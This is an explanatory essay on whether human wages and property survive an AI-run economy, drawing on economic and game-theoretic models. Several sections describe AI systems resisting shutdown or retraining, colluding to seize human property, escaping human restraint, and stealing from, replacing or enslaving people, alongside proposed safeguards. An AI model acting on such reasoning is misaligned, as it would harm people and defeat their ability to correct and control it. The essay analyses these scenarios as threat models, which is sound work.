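Comparative advantage doesn't protect workers if AI competes with them for the things they need to stay alive. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that it could make more sense to use the inputs that sustain a person to produce AI labour. Suppose the land and energy that support one worker could instead run AI systems that do the work of ten. The owners of those systems could pay up to ten workers' wages for the land and energy. The worker, with only one wage, would be outbid and unable to afford food, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in something.

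Smith accepts this exception. He says that if more energy is enough to produce more compute, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. Something similar happened to horses, which lost out to other uses of city land and people's time when motor vehicles arrived. He doubts that energy will be the only constraint, since the cost of a chip factory roughly doubles every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. He also expects governments to intervene, and by 2026 he was recommending laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

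His case for wages therefore depends partly on a law that somebody has to enforce against the owners of AI. It also depends on those owners being human, and one of the worries he lists is that AI systems may demand ownership for themselves.

### Work that people want people to do

People may also keep some jobs because customers want a human. In 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world champion, chess was more popular than it had been in decades. People like to watch other people push their limits, and many would rather have a hand-made chair than an identical one from a factory. They may also want someone who feels what they are feeling, for example when they are dying, and an AI system may recognise grief very well without feeling anything.

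Preferences for human workers can change, and few people would insist on a human doctor if an AI doctor were far more likely to cure them. Restrepo suggests that, with enough compute, an AI therapist who is always available and knows the patient perfectly would make up for the missing human touch, so the preference only raises the amount of compute needed to replace a person. That is plausible when patients mainly want to get better. It is less convincing for a live concert or a funeral, where a large part of what people are paying for is the human being, which more compute can't supply.

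Another weakness of these jobs is that they bring in no money from the AI economy if only people want human services. Suppose everyone in a town receives a transfer of 10 and earns 4 by cutting hair or singing for the others. Each person then spends 4 of their 14 on neighbours' services and 10 on food and electricity from the AI economy. Wages make up more than a quarter of each person's income but bring no money into the town. If the transfers stopped, people could still sing for each other but couldn't pay for food. The town could earn money for food only if AI systems, or people who owned assets, also bought its services.

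Many people also think a human ought to do certain tasks, such as sentencing a criminal or ordering a soldier to shoot, whatever they would prefer as customers. Better AI would answer some of their objections but not others. Someone who wants a human judge because judges can explain their decisions should change their mind if AI explains its decisions better, but this gives no reason to change to someone who thinks only a human may judge another human. That second belief could keep people in work however good AI becomes, but only as many as there are such posts, and only if whoever controls the courts respects it.

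### Physical work

Tasks that people find effortless, such as folding a shirt or walking through a crowded room, are often very hard for machines, while arithmetic is easy for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to Restrepo's equations. If some essential physical task cannot be automated, the labour share never reaches zero.

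In Bara's numerical example, thinking and physical work each account for half of output, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking. Compute grows by about 22% a year. AI can do all the thinking after 11.5 years, and the labour share is then about half. It stays there for about 80 years, until AI can also do the physical work, and then falls to zero.

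Eighty years would matter to several generations, but the figure is sensitive to how fast compute grows. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the cumulative compute devoted to frontier AI models is doubling every six months. If all compute grew that fast, AI could do the physical work after about 13 years, instead of the 92 years implied by 22% annual growth. Such fast growth may well not last 13 years, but 22% is not a safe assumption either.

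Bara's argument implies a permanent labour share only if compute is limited or there is an essential task that no amount of compute can do. Such a task would contradict Restrepo's premise, because automation would never be complete. Its existence is also a strong claim, since an ordinary human body does the tasks in question on the energy from three meals a day. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that people who work with their hands might keep their bargaining power for longer. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect a shortage of robots to favour manual workers for a time.

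### Rising wages so far

The labour share has already been falling. In the United States it went from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures in Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They argue that further automation would probably raise wages anyway. The hourly wage is the labour share times output per hour:

$$w = \lambda \cdot \frac{Y}{L}$$

Automation lowers the labour share $\lambda$ but raises output per hour $Y/L$, and the wage rises if the second effect is larger. Autor and Kausik estimate from US data for 1954–2019 that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. For the wage to rise that much, output per hour has to rise by about 3.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in US real wages over the period to the falling labour share. Their estimates for eleven other rich countries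 also suggest that a lower labour share would raise wages.

This is good evidence against treating a falling labour share as proof of falling pay, but it is much weaker evidence about full automation. In the paper's own proof, for any given amount of capital per worker, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero. Wages peak at some share between zero and today's, and automation beyond that point lowers them. If capital per worker keeps growing, the peak moves, so a vanishing share doesn't by itself mean a vanishing wage. But we can't learn much about an economy with a labour share of 1% from data on one with a share of around 60%.

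Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If labor's share of income falls because firms have gained market power, they would expect wages to fall with it, so their result is less reassuring about an AI-run economy made up of a few giant firms.

### Why current data cannot settle the question

As of September 2026, Growiec and colleagues describe the economic effects of AI as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this mainly to the time firms need to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it, a process that can lower productivity at first. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, similarly distinguishes the share of tasks AI could take over from the share firms actually hand to it, which depends on cost and profit. Weak effects today could therefore mean either that AI can't do the work or that firms haven't yet started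 using it.

The effects that do exist are mixed. In customer support, for example, AI assistants have helped inexperienced workers most, yet AI seems to be displacing entry-level workers overall. A tool that makes beginners better at some tasks may also let a firm manage with fewer of them.

Even perfect data on today's jobs can't settle what human work will earn once AI can do every task, because wages can rise right up to the point at which they collapse. Take a radiologist who reads scans and explains the results to patients. When AI takes over the scans, she spends all her time explaining. If AI makes the rest of the economy richer and explaining is a bottleneck, her pay goes up. In the version of Restrepo's model in which compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, her pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces her when AI learns to explain results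 too. Before then, her pay would rise in the same way even if AI were never going to learn this.

The same thing can happen to the whole economy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages grow without limit if a few tasks remain that only people can do, and collapse if none remain. According to Smith's summary of their model, human work complements machines until AI can do every task, then abruptly becomes a poor substitute for them. The collapse is only partial, because comparative advantage still gives human work some value, but wage data from a year earlier may show little sign of it.

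Better evidence would come from occupations in which AI can already do every task at a price firms are willing to pay. If Restrepo is right, pay in those occupations should follow the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, even while wages elsewhere are rising. A rise in average wages would not be evidence against his claim, because most workers would still have tasks that AI can't do.

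## Whether people could live on what they own

Retired people can live without working if they own assets that provide an income, such as shares, a rental house or a claim on a pension fund. If human work loses most of its value, perhaps everyone could live this way. People, and the companies and governments they run, own nearly all of the world's capital today. If AI systems produced the goods and services and people kept the profits, nobody would have to depend on an AI allocator choosing to provide for them.

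In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) describes a future in which humanity becomes a class of rentiers, people who live on the returns from property. He grants that this is possible, and perhaps the closest to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But he doesn't think it will happen by default in a competitive AI economy, whatever people own at the start.

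### How much a person would need

Someone who spends $30,000 a year could live on the returns from $600,000 of capital if it earns 5% a year after inflation, or from $200,000 if it earns 15%. Fast growth would therefore help, but many people own far less than $200,000. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. A commenter on Millidge's essay points out that 7% of US tax returns include rental income, and thinks most of the people filing them could not live on the rent alone.

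A person with small savings can't solve the problem by waiting for them to grow. At a 15% annual return, $20,000 takes more than 16 years to become $200,000, even if she spends none of it. Governments could give everyone an equal, unsellable claim on capital income, an idea known as universal basic capital (UBC). But this would only divide the income from capital that people own, and AI systems may come to own most of the capital.

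### A shrinking share of a growing economy

This happens in the dual economy described earlier, even though its AI systems respect human property. The AI part of the economy gets all the benefit of faster growth and depends less and less on the human part.

Growiec and colleagues describe this without giving growth rates. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital and their capital grows by 30% a year, while people start with the other 99% and theirs grows by 5%.

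| Year | AI systems' capital | People's capital | AI systems' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 161 | 8% |
| 20 | 190 | 263 | 42% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 428 | 86% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 697 | 98% |

Little seems to change in the first ten years, but after 30 years AI systems own most of the capital. Even so, people's wealth has more than quadrupled by then.

Capital grows at the rate it earns minus the fraction of it that its owner spends each year, so people's capital could grow much more slowly than the AI systems' capital for either of two reasons. It might grow at 5% because people own things that earn only 5%, such as old office buildings, and spend none of the income. Or it might earn 30%, like the AI systems' capital, while people spend 25% of it every year.

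If spending is the cause, thrift would help. If people earned 30% on their capital and spent only 1% of it each year, AI systems would need almost 600 years to catch up. But people would have very little to spend in the first years. In the earlier example of an economy without customers, machines worth 400 produced 100 a year, of which people had consumed 80. One percent of people's capital is about 4. At 29% growth, their spending would take about 12 years to get back to 80, so they would need wages or transfers in the meantime.

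*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay on wealth after AGI before disagreeing with it. The essay argues that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. This argument is about rich and poor people, and it applies to people and AI systems only if people can invest in whatever the AI systems are building.

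People might not be able to live on what they own. Firms sell shares to raise money, and a firm run by AI systems that pays for new factories out of its own profits doesn't need to, so people and their advisers may find no shares to buy. People could own every company that exists today and still have no claim on the ones that matter in 30 years. Something similar happened to European landowners as industry grew. Many kept their land, but land became a smaller part of their countries' wealth.

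### Keeping money among people

People might slow the loss by buying from each other instead of from AI. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, illustrate this with a trading game between two people, whom we can call Helen and Hugo, and one AI agent. There is one unit of money. Only whoever holds it can buy anything, and the seller then holds it. The benefit to the buyer is as follows:

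| Buyer | Buys from the AI agent | Buys from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Helen | 100 | 5 (from Hugo) |
| Hugo | 80 | 100 (from Helen) |
| AI agent | 1,000 (does the job itself) | 30 (from either) |

The AI agent always does best by doing its own work, so once it has the money, it never gives it back. Hugo should buy from Helen, who offers him more than the AI agent does. Helen has a harder choice. She can buy from the AI agent and get 100 once, or buy from Hugo and get 5 every second round, because Hugo keeps returning the money to her. If she values a benefit one round later at a fraction $\gamma$ of the same benefit now, buying from Hugo is worth

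$$5+5\gamma^2+5\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is more than 100 if $\gamma$ is above about 0.975. So if Helen is patient enough, both people do better by avoiding the AI agent, even though it offers her 20 times as much per purchase. Yang and colleagues show that nobody can then gain by changing only their own strategy.

The result is much weaker with more people. Helen holds back from buying from AI because the money she gives Hugo comes straight back to her. If that money had to pass through a thousand people with payoffs like hers before it returned, she would buy from a neighbour only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.99995. In a real country, each person would prefer to buy from AI while everyone else bought locally.

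The game also leaves out ownership. If Helen and Hugo owned the AI agent, their payments to it could come back to them as dividends, and they could enjoy its better services without losing their money. Boycotting AI makes the most sense for people who own no part of it, but they would also give up the most, since they could not afford much to begin with.

### When a smaller share means less to live on

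Owning 14% of the world's capital instead of 99% would not make people poorer unless the prices of the things they need rose faster than their wealth. The price of a chair made by robots may hardly rise, because robots can make more chairs. Land and energy prices may rise more, because nobody can make much more land and energy supply may grow more slowly than demand.

In the example, total wealth grows about 30-fold in 30 years. If people and AI systems always spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price also rises about 30-fold. People's wealth grows only 4.3-fold, so they can afford about a seventh as much land as before. Suppose energy prices rise as fast as land prices and all other prices stay the same. A household whose spending had grown in line with people's wealth could no longer afford everything it used to buy if land and energy had made up more than about 11% of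 its budget. It might have to live in a smaller home and eat less, even though it could buy four times as many chairs.

Higher land prices would hurt tenants most. A family that already owns its house and a field doesn't have to pay them, and can sell at a large profit. Someone who put the same savings into a furniture company may no longer be able to afford a field. So what people own matters as well as how much, and land would be among the safest things to hold if the law continued to protect ownership of it. The conflict over resources that Growiec and colleagues fear might not arise if the AI economy operated entirely in space.

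Hanson, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, is less worried about people being outbid. He says that richer families may one day outbid your descendants for sea views, but that they are less of a threat if they prefer mountains. The same would be true of AI systems that wanted asteroids. Hanson also thinks modest savings today could keep many descendants alive if property rights are secure, because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above what people need to survive.

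### Why AI systems might leave property alone

AI systems that ran the economy might be able to take whatever people owned, since legal title to property is worth something only if others respect it.

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares living among far more capable robots with choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices, company they like and safety from theft. They don't need the locals to share their values. Hanson thinks we should likewise care less about whether robots share our values than about whether they share a law with us. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves.

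Robots might have selfish reasons to obey the law, besides being designed to. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests two. A robot that wanted to rob people would have to win over those who hold most of the power to enforce the law, and any robot it approached could report it. If the robbery succeeded, each robber would then belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities, and could be in the next minority it robs. These reasons bear on a reader's objection that if we can build robots to obey the law, we can also give them other good values, which is fair if robots will obey only because somebody designed them to.

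Assadi develops this second reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi accepts that they don't partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops from peasants, and the economy collapsed. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't attribute the whole collapse to the loss of property rights.

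Assadi argues that robbing people would show every AI system that property is unsafe, even if those people did nothing useful and only collected rent. He proposes giving AI systems property rights of their own, so that they too would have something to lose if property rights broke down. He adds that AI systems with wages could choose whether to repay the cost of their training, which would give companies a commercial reason to train AI systems that want to repay it.

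Timing would also help keep AI systems within human law. At first, people will own nearly all the factories and power stations, and AI systems that rent them can grow much faster than AI systems that set up on their own in a desert. By the time the AI systems no longer need to rent, most of their wealth may consist of contracts and titles under human law. They probably wouldn't abandon that wealth to avoid a moderate tax, but they might to avoid a tax of 99%.

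*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also proposes that AI systems have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations do. Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI system is the property of a company that can switch it off or retrain it. If the system's goals differ from the company's, it has reason to resist, and the company has reason to act before it can. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking means defecting. They argue that a right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem because people could not credibly promise to respect it forever. Contracts work better, in their view, because each small trade benefits both sides, and a long series of trades can be worth more than winning a conflict.

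Some safety researchers would rather stop misaligned AI systems from gaining so much independence. *Consider granting AIs freedom* presents legal rights as an entirely different approach from such control.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal protects workers better than owners. An AI system that killed a bookkeeper would lose her labor but could still use her land. If people have only property to offer, the prospect of future trade gives AI systems little reason to leave them alone. AI systems would still have a reason to avoid a fight, because people could destroy what they own before losing it. For example, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might harm AI systems a great deal and people only modestly.

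They also make an exception for the most capable AI systems, which could defeat people with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trading with them. In their view, if the first AI systems considered for rights are already that powerful, people will die whether or not the systems get rights.

In a dual economy, AI systems that people can still restrain would use their property rights to get richer, and might eventually become impossible to restrain. To address this serious problem, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and would fine them heavily for trying. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, which would remove one way for the AI share of the economy to grow quickly.

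People could also own the firms while AI systems ran them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company run by AI managers. It can hold assets and go to court, but it must have identifiable human owners. People would legally own everything the AI systems built, but Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to eventually pursue the goals of its top AI managers. A manager whose goal is to get more compute will tend to avoid paying dividends, so the owners could receive very little from a company worth billions.

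### Taking from humans alone

AI systems' fear that their own property would be taken next protects people only if the systems can't agree on where the taking will stop. Taking only from humans would be an unusually clear place to stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that if an obvious line separates the robbers from their victims, each robber can count on the others to join in, and the theft looks like a special case that nobody will repeat. It therefore recommends that robots and people live under the same laws, and welcomes a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, so that the line is hard to draw.

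That advice conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's safeguards. A law that forbids only AI systems from copying themselves or keeping secrets clearly distinguishes them from people. The conflict may be unavoidable, because people also need protection from AI systems that grow powerful too quickly.

Assadi replies that AI systems would not necessarily see humans as the natural group to rob. If AI systems and people work together in many organisations, each side in a conflict might also include both. He adds that AI systems without rights share a grievance, so giving them rights would make them less likely to unite against people.

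Assadi also doubts that AI systems could coordinate perfectly. Even rational parties can fail to reach an agreement because they hide what they can do or can't commit to keeping their word. Simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, but Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AI systems might build another one to enforce a treaty between them, but one of the builders could hide a back door in it.

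This reply is weaker if most AI systems are copies of a few models. Copies with the same goals have less to hide from each other and less reason to fear being the next victim. Even different models might cooperate to take people's property, since they would only need to agree to leave each other's property alone.

Assadi's historical cases are mixed. In India, the British let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, Europeans killed many of the inhabitants, who had been isolated for about 12,000 years, and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He concludes that AI systems are more likely to rob people if a separate and far stronger AI society appears suddenly than if AI systems join human organisations gradually.

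A lot therefore depends on how quickly the change happens. A sudden change might come from AI systems improving their own software in a feedback loop. The loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Assadi thinks recent progress in AI has perhaps a 50% chance of meeting that condition. But he puts the chance of a sudden change of this kind at only 5–10%, because chips and data from outside would be in short supply during it.

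The removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s is a harder case for him. He says it harmed the United States a lot by making other tribes less willing to trust American offers. But that harm didn't prevent the removal, and settlers generally went on trusting each other's land titles. Settlers could all distinguish themselves from the Cherokees, so robbing the Cherokees did not destroy property rights among the settlers.

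Evidence from within one country is also hard to interpret. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that we can't learn much from the fact that nobody robs the elderly, because most people wouldn't want to rob them. Groups that many people dislike make a better test. The essay guesses, without offering systematic evidence, that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, though still worse than others.

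The AI systems' incentive to take people's property also changes over time. In the dilution example, taking everything people own would more than double the AI systems' capital in year 20. In year 30 it would add only 16%, the equivalent of seven months of normal growth, and by year 50 only about three days' growth. A gain that small would hardly justify the risk of a fight, unless people still owned the land, energy or minerals that limit the AI systems' growth. AI systems would have the most reason to take those assets, which would also protect people best against rising prices.

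### Losing property within the law

*Dos Capital* questions the assumption that people will keep most of the world's capital, or any real control over the future. Even if AI systems broke no law and courts enforced every contract and title, people could lose what they own through the decisions of managers and lawmakers.

Suppose people own all 100 shares of a company, worth 1 each, and its AI managers sell 900 new shares to funds run by other AI systems. If the funds pay 1 per share, the company is now worth 1,000 and people own 10% of it. Their shares are still worth 100, so they have lost influence but no money. If the funds pay only 0.1 per share, the company is worth 190 and people's shares are worth 19. Today, shareholders can often challenge such a sale in court. That would be harder if the managers were much better at making a low price look fair than shareholders and judges were at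 recognizing that it wasn't.

Taxes could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose a family owns ten hectares that AI firms would like to rent. If the state taxes land at 30% of its rental value, the family can rent out three hectares to pay the tax and live on the other seven. At 95%, it has half a hectare left for its own use. A tax on minerals or other scarce materials would work similarly. AI landowners would pay the same rate, but they could afford it from what they produced on the land.

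AI systems would probably fear such a tax as a precedent less than they would fear open theft, since it follows a published rule and they can work out what it will cost them. It also wouldn't reduce production much. Salib and Goldstein note that governments rarely tax foreign companies or non-citizens so heavily that their rights become worthless, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. This is reassuring for people who could stop working or take their business elsewhere, but not for landowners, because land can't be moved and is just as useful to a data centre if its owners are unhappy.

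Before they lose their influence, people could write tax exemptions into law, for example for homes and enough farmland to feed everyone. They could also refuse to let AI systems vote. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights, but note that without those rights, a human government might tax away everything AI systems own. Whichever side controls tax law can tax the other's property so heavily that its owners earn nothing from it.

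A commenter on Millidge's essay accepts that people will probably lose control even if everything happens peacefully, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. That may be right for someone who cares mainly about how minds of any kind fare, but it doesn't help a family that has to live on half a hectare.

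## When self-interested AI systems would go on paying people

AI systems that cared nothing for people might still keep them fed if they gained from it, just as a farmer with no affection for her cows feeds them because she sells their milk. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) works out when such a reason would be enough. He imagines an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own. He goes through four cases, each putting people in a weaker position than the last, and argues that in all of them the AI system could still have a reason not to take everything.

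### Four reasons not to take everything

In the mildest case, a human government can still punish the AI system, for example by fining it or capping its electricity. The system either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals the zinc, people decide whether to punish it. The payoffs below follow Thompson's ranking, but the numbers are illustrative.

| | AI system gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the zinc | 5 | 50 |
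| It steals and people do nothing | 100 | −80 |
| It steals and people punish it | −50 | −30 |

People would lose 80 by putting up with the theft and only 30 by punishing it, so the AI system has to expect punishment and buys the zinc instead. But if people would lose 90 by punishing it, perhaps because they would have to shut down a power grid they also need, they would put up with the theft, and the system would steal. People therefore need a punishment they would still want to carry out after the zinc had been stolen.

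Thompson next supposes that the AI system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. It can steal all the zinc in its territory, or it can skim, which means taking only some of it. If it steals, people move part of their production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. Say that stealing brings in 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while skimming brings in 40 every year. Let $\gamma$ again be the weight on next year's benefits relative to this year's. Skimming is then at least as good as stealing when

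$$\frac{40}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;100+\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Skimming every year is at least as profitable for an AI system as stealing if its discount factor $\gamma$ is at least $(S-T)/(S-s)$, where $S$ is the gain from stealing in the first year, $T$ is the yearly gain from skimming, and $s$ is the yearly gain once people have moved. In the example, this threshold is 2/3. People also need a better place to move to. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less from them, for example because it wants less zinc, and he accepts that people lose this protection if the AI systems collude.

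In the next case, a single AI system rules people who cannot leave. Thompson borrows from Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory benefits when its subjects produce more. If the system takes everything, people have little reason to produce much the next year. So it taxes them instead if it is patient enough, which is the same condition as for skimming.

Thompson expects an AI system to meet that condition, because software has no natural lifespan and almost all of its existence lies in the future. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers suggest as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more predatory. He also thinks a ruler might commit to a fixed tax rate, since people who trust the rate will produce more. He argues that even a system that enslaved people would have reason to feed, heal and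 educate them as far as this raised their output.

But patience protects people in this case only because Thompson gives the system no way to replace them. Suppose the system could spend one year building robots and earning nothing, and then get 70 a year from the land that people used to live on.

| | Impatient system ($\gamma=0.5$) | Patient system ($\gamma=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Steal everything | 110 | 190 |
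| Tax people | 80 | 400 |
| Replace people with robots | 70 | 630 |

With these numbers, taxing people is never the system's best option, however patient it is. An impatient system does better by stealing from them, and a patient one does better by replacing them.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI system has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income from people to protect. The model draws on research into bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People first decide whether to produce a surplus of zinc or only what they use themselves. If they produce a surplus, the system steals it. If they don't, stealing isn't worth the effort, and the system can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If buying zinc is worth 30 to the system, and ignoring people to work on something else is worth 24, it will pay in advance as long as it values a later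 delivery at least 80% as much as an immediate one. People then deliver, because otherwise the system would take what little they have.

Thompson says people are worse off here than under the patient ruler, which is hard to reconcile with his payoffs. People who receive an advance get the full price for their zinc, whereas the ruler pays nothing for what it takes. The case is bleak mainly because it is fragile. People have to survive on so little that the AI system doesn't bother to steal it, and the system must lack the time or means to enslave them, since otherwise it would not need to pay them in advance.

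| Who or what restrains the AI system | What the case needs | What people live on |
|---|---|---|
| A human government | Punishing a theft costs people less than the theft | The full price of their zinc |
| Rival AI systems | People can move, a rival takes less, the system is patient | What they produce, minus what the system skims |
| The system's own future income | The system is patient and can't do better by replacing people | What they produce, minus the tax |
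| People's refusal to produce | Bare subsistence isn't worth stealing, nobody can force people to work, the system can wait for delivery | The full price of their zinc, in advance |

All four cases also require people to produce something the AI system wants. If people produced nothing, a government might still protect them from theft, but the system would have no reason to buy from them. Rival systems would not compete for them, a ruler could not tax them, and they would have no output to withhold.

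None of these arrangements includes a transfer either, since people sell zinc or keep part of what they have made. Someone who can't work would get nothing from the AI system unless supporting them made other people more productive. Thompson's cases could keep a working population alive, but they offer no reason for the secondary economy Amodei suggested, in which people receive resources for things the AI systems don't need.

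### How a bargain can leave people worse off than before

Thompson mainly asks whether people would escape the worst. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the stricter test of the pre-AI baseline. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share $x$, and their payoff is

$$u = 1-e^{-sx}$$

Here $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, $s$ was 1 and people had all the resources, so the pre-AI baseline is $1-e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. AI raises $s$, which lets people reach the same payoff with a smaller share. Setting $1-e^{-sx}$ equal to $1-e^{-1}$ gives $sx=1$, so the share that restores the baseline is

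$$x=\frac{1}{s}$$

If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them.

The AI side produces $\kappa(1-x)$, where $\kappa$ is its capability, as long as people get at least the small share that keeps their work and institutions going. If they get less than that, it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of this amount. $\theta$ is the AI's independence. At 0 it can do nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all. By keeping everything and working alone, the AI gets $\theta\kappa$. If it cares nothing for people, it therefore gains from dealing with them only if $\kappa(1-x)$ is more than $\theta\kappa$, which means that $x$ has to be less than $1-\theta$. Both sides can gain only if

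$$\frac{1}{s}<1-\theta$$

(The share that keeps people working also has to be less than $1-\theta$. Let us put it at 2%.)

With $s=10$ and $\theta=0.2$, giving people any share between 10% and 80% leaves both sides better off than they would be alone. With $\theta=0.95$, the AI would give up at most 5%, but people need at least 10%, so no share works for both. The limit for $s=10$ is $\theta=0.9$. The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because an AI that is a million times as capable gains a million times as much from cooperation but could also produce a million times as much alone.

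Even when a mutually beneficial share exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed. In that case, the AI systems would still exist and could fight people or outbid them for land, energy and materials, so people could end up with less than they had before AI. Mohseni therefore sets people's disagreement point at $(1-\delta)$ times the baseline, where $\delta$ is the fraction they would lose.

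Suppose they would lose half, which puts their disagreement point at about 0.32. Mohseni assumes that the two sides agree on the share that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. Bargaining power covers advantages such as patience and speed. For $s=10$ and $\theta=0.2$, the results are as follows:

| AI's share of the bargaining power | People's share of resources | People's payoff (baseline 0.63) |
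|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 9.6% | 0.62 |
| Almost 100% | 3.8% | 0.32 |

The AI in this example would lose 80% of its potential output without people, yet in the bottom row people end up with half of what they had before AI. Nobody has attacked them or broken an agreement, and they could not do better by refusing. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection is in the same position. She would rather pay than have her windows smashed, but she was better off before the gang arrived.

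At $\theta=0.95$, bargaining power hardly matters, because people will accept anything above 3.8% and the AI will refuse anything above 5%. They settle between those figures, which gives people a payoff of 0.32 to 0.39.

Mohseni also simulates what happens as the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. People fall below the baseline when $\theta$ is about 0.34, although a mutually beneficial share exists until $\theta$ reaches 0.67. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, a mutually beneficial share exists in 62%, but an AI that doesn't care about people agrees to such a share in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that bargaining can fail to produce a mutually beneficial share in many cases where one exists.

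People may have another kind of leverage if they can damage the AI economy. If the AI no longer needs them and $s=10$, it will accept a share that restores their baseline only if they could otherwise destroy more than 10% of what it can produce. Suppose they could cripple chip production, as Salib and Goldstein suggested, and this would reduce the AI's output by 20. That loss is 20% of output when the AI produces 100 but only 2% when it produces 1,000, so the damage people can threaten has to grow with the AI economy.

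### Competition on each side

Competition between AI systems helps people in Mohseni's model, as it does in Thompson's. If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, they push the human share up to $1-\theta$, the full value of what people supply, but no higher, because competition doesn't increase that value. This limit is 80% of resources when $\theta$ is 0.2 and 5% when $\theta$ is 0.95.

Competition among people lowers what the AI pays them. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI buys from whichever asks least, and the price falls until each group gets only what it would have had without a deal (its disagreement point). This happens however badly the AI needs the product. Thompson treats humanity as a single seller that can hold out for an advance, but millions of separate zinc miners would undercut each other.

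People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population control a vital input, such as computing and its supply chain. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, this group stays above its baseline until $\theta$ passes 0.92, while everyone else is already below it at $\theta=0.5$. The gap arises because he assumes that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. That seems reasonable for people with nothing scarce to sell, but it means the average across humanity could look good while most people were worse off than before.

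### Why the stronger side can't promise today's terms

People have the most leverage early on, while AI systems still depend on them. They might use it to negotiate permanent terms, such as a fixed share of output. But AI systems that later became much stronger would have no reason to keep to those terms.

The political scientist Fearon analysed this problem for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). To apply his reasoning here, suppose people and AI systems share output worth 1 a year, and both value each year's output at 90% of the previous year's. All output from now on is then worth 10. A conflict would cost each side 1, and the winner would take all the output. People would have a 50% chance of winning a conflict today, but only a 20% chance from next year on.

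Fighting today is worth $0.5\times 10-1=4$ to each side. An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each, so both prefer it. But next year the AI systems could get $0.8\times 10-1=7$ by fighting, so they would no longer accept 5. The most they can credibly offer people is all of this year's output, worth 1, plus 3 of the 10 from next year on, worth 2.7 today. That totals 3.7, which is less than the 4 people would get by fighting now, so they would do better to fight.

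Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far in one period that the rising side gains more than both sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, what the AI systems can expect from fighting rises from 4 to 7, or 6.3 in today's terms. This gain of 2.3 is more than the 2 that both sides together would save by not fighting.

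In this example, neither side has misjudged the other or wants a fight for its own sake. Fearon emphasises that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. For people, that peace could be one of the bargains in Mohseni's model that leave them below the pre-AI baseline.

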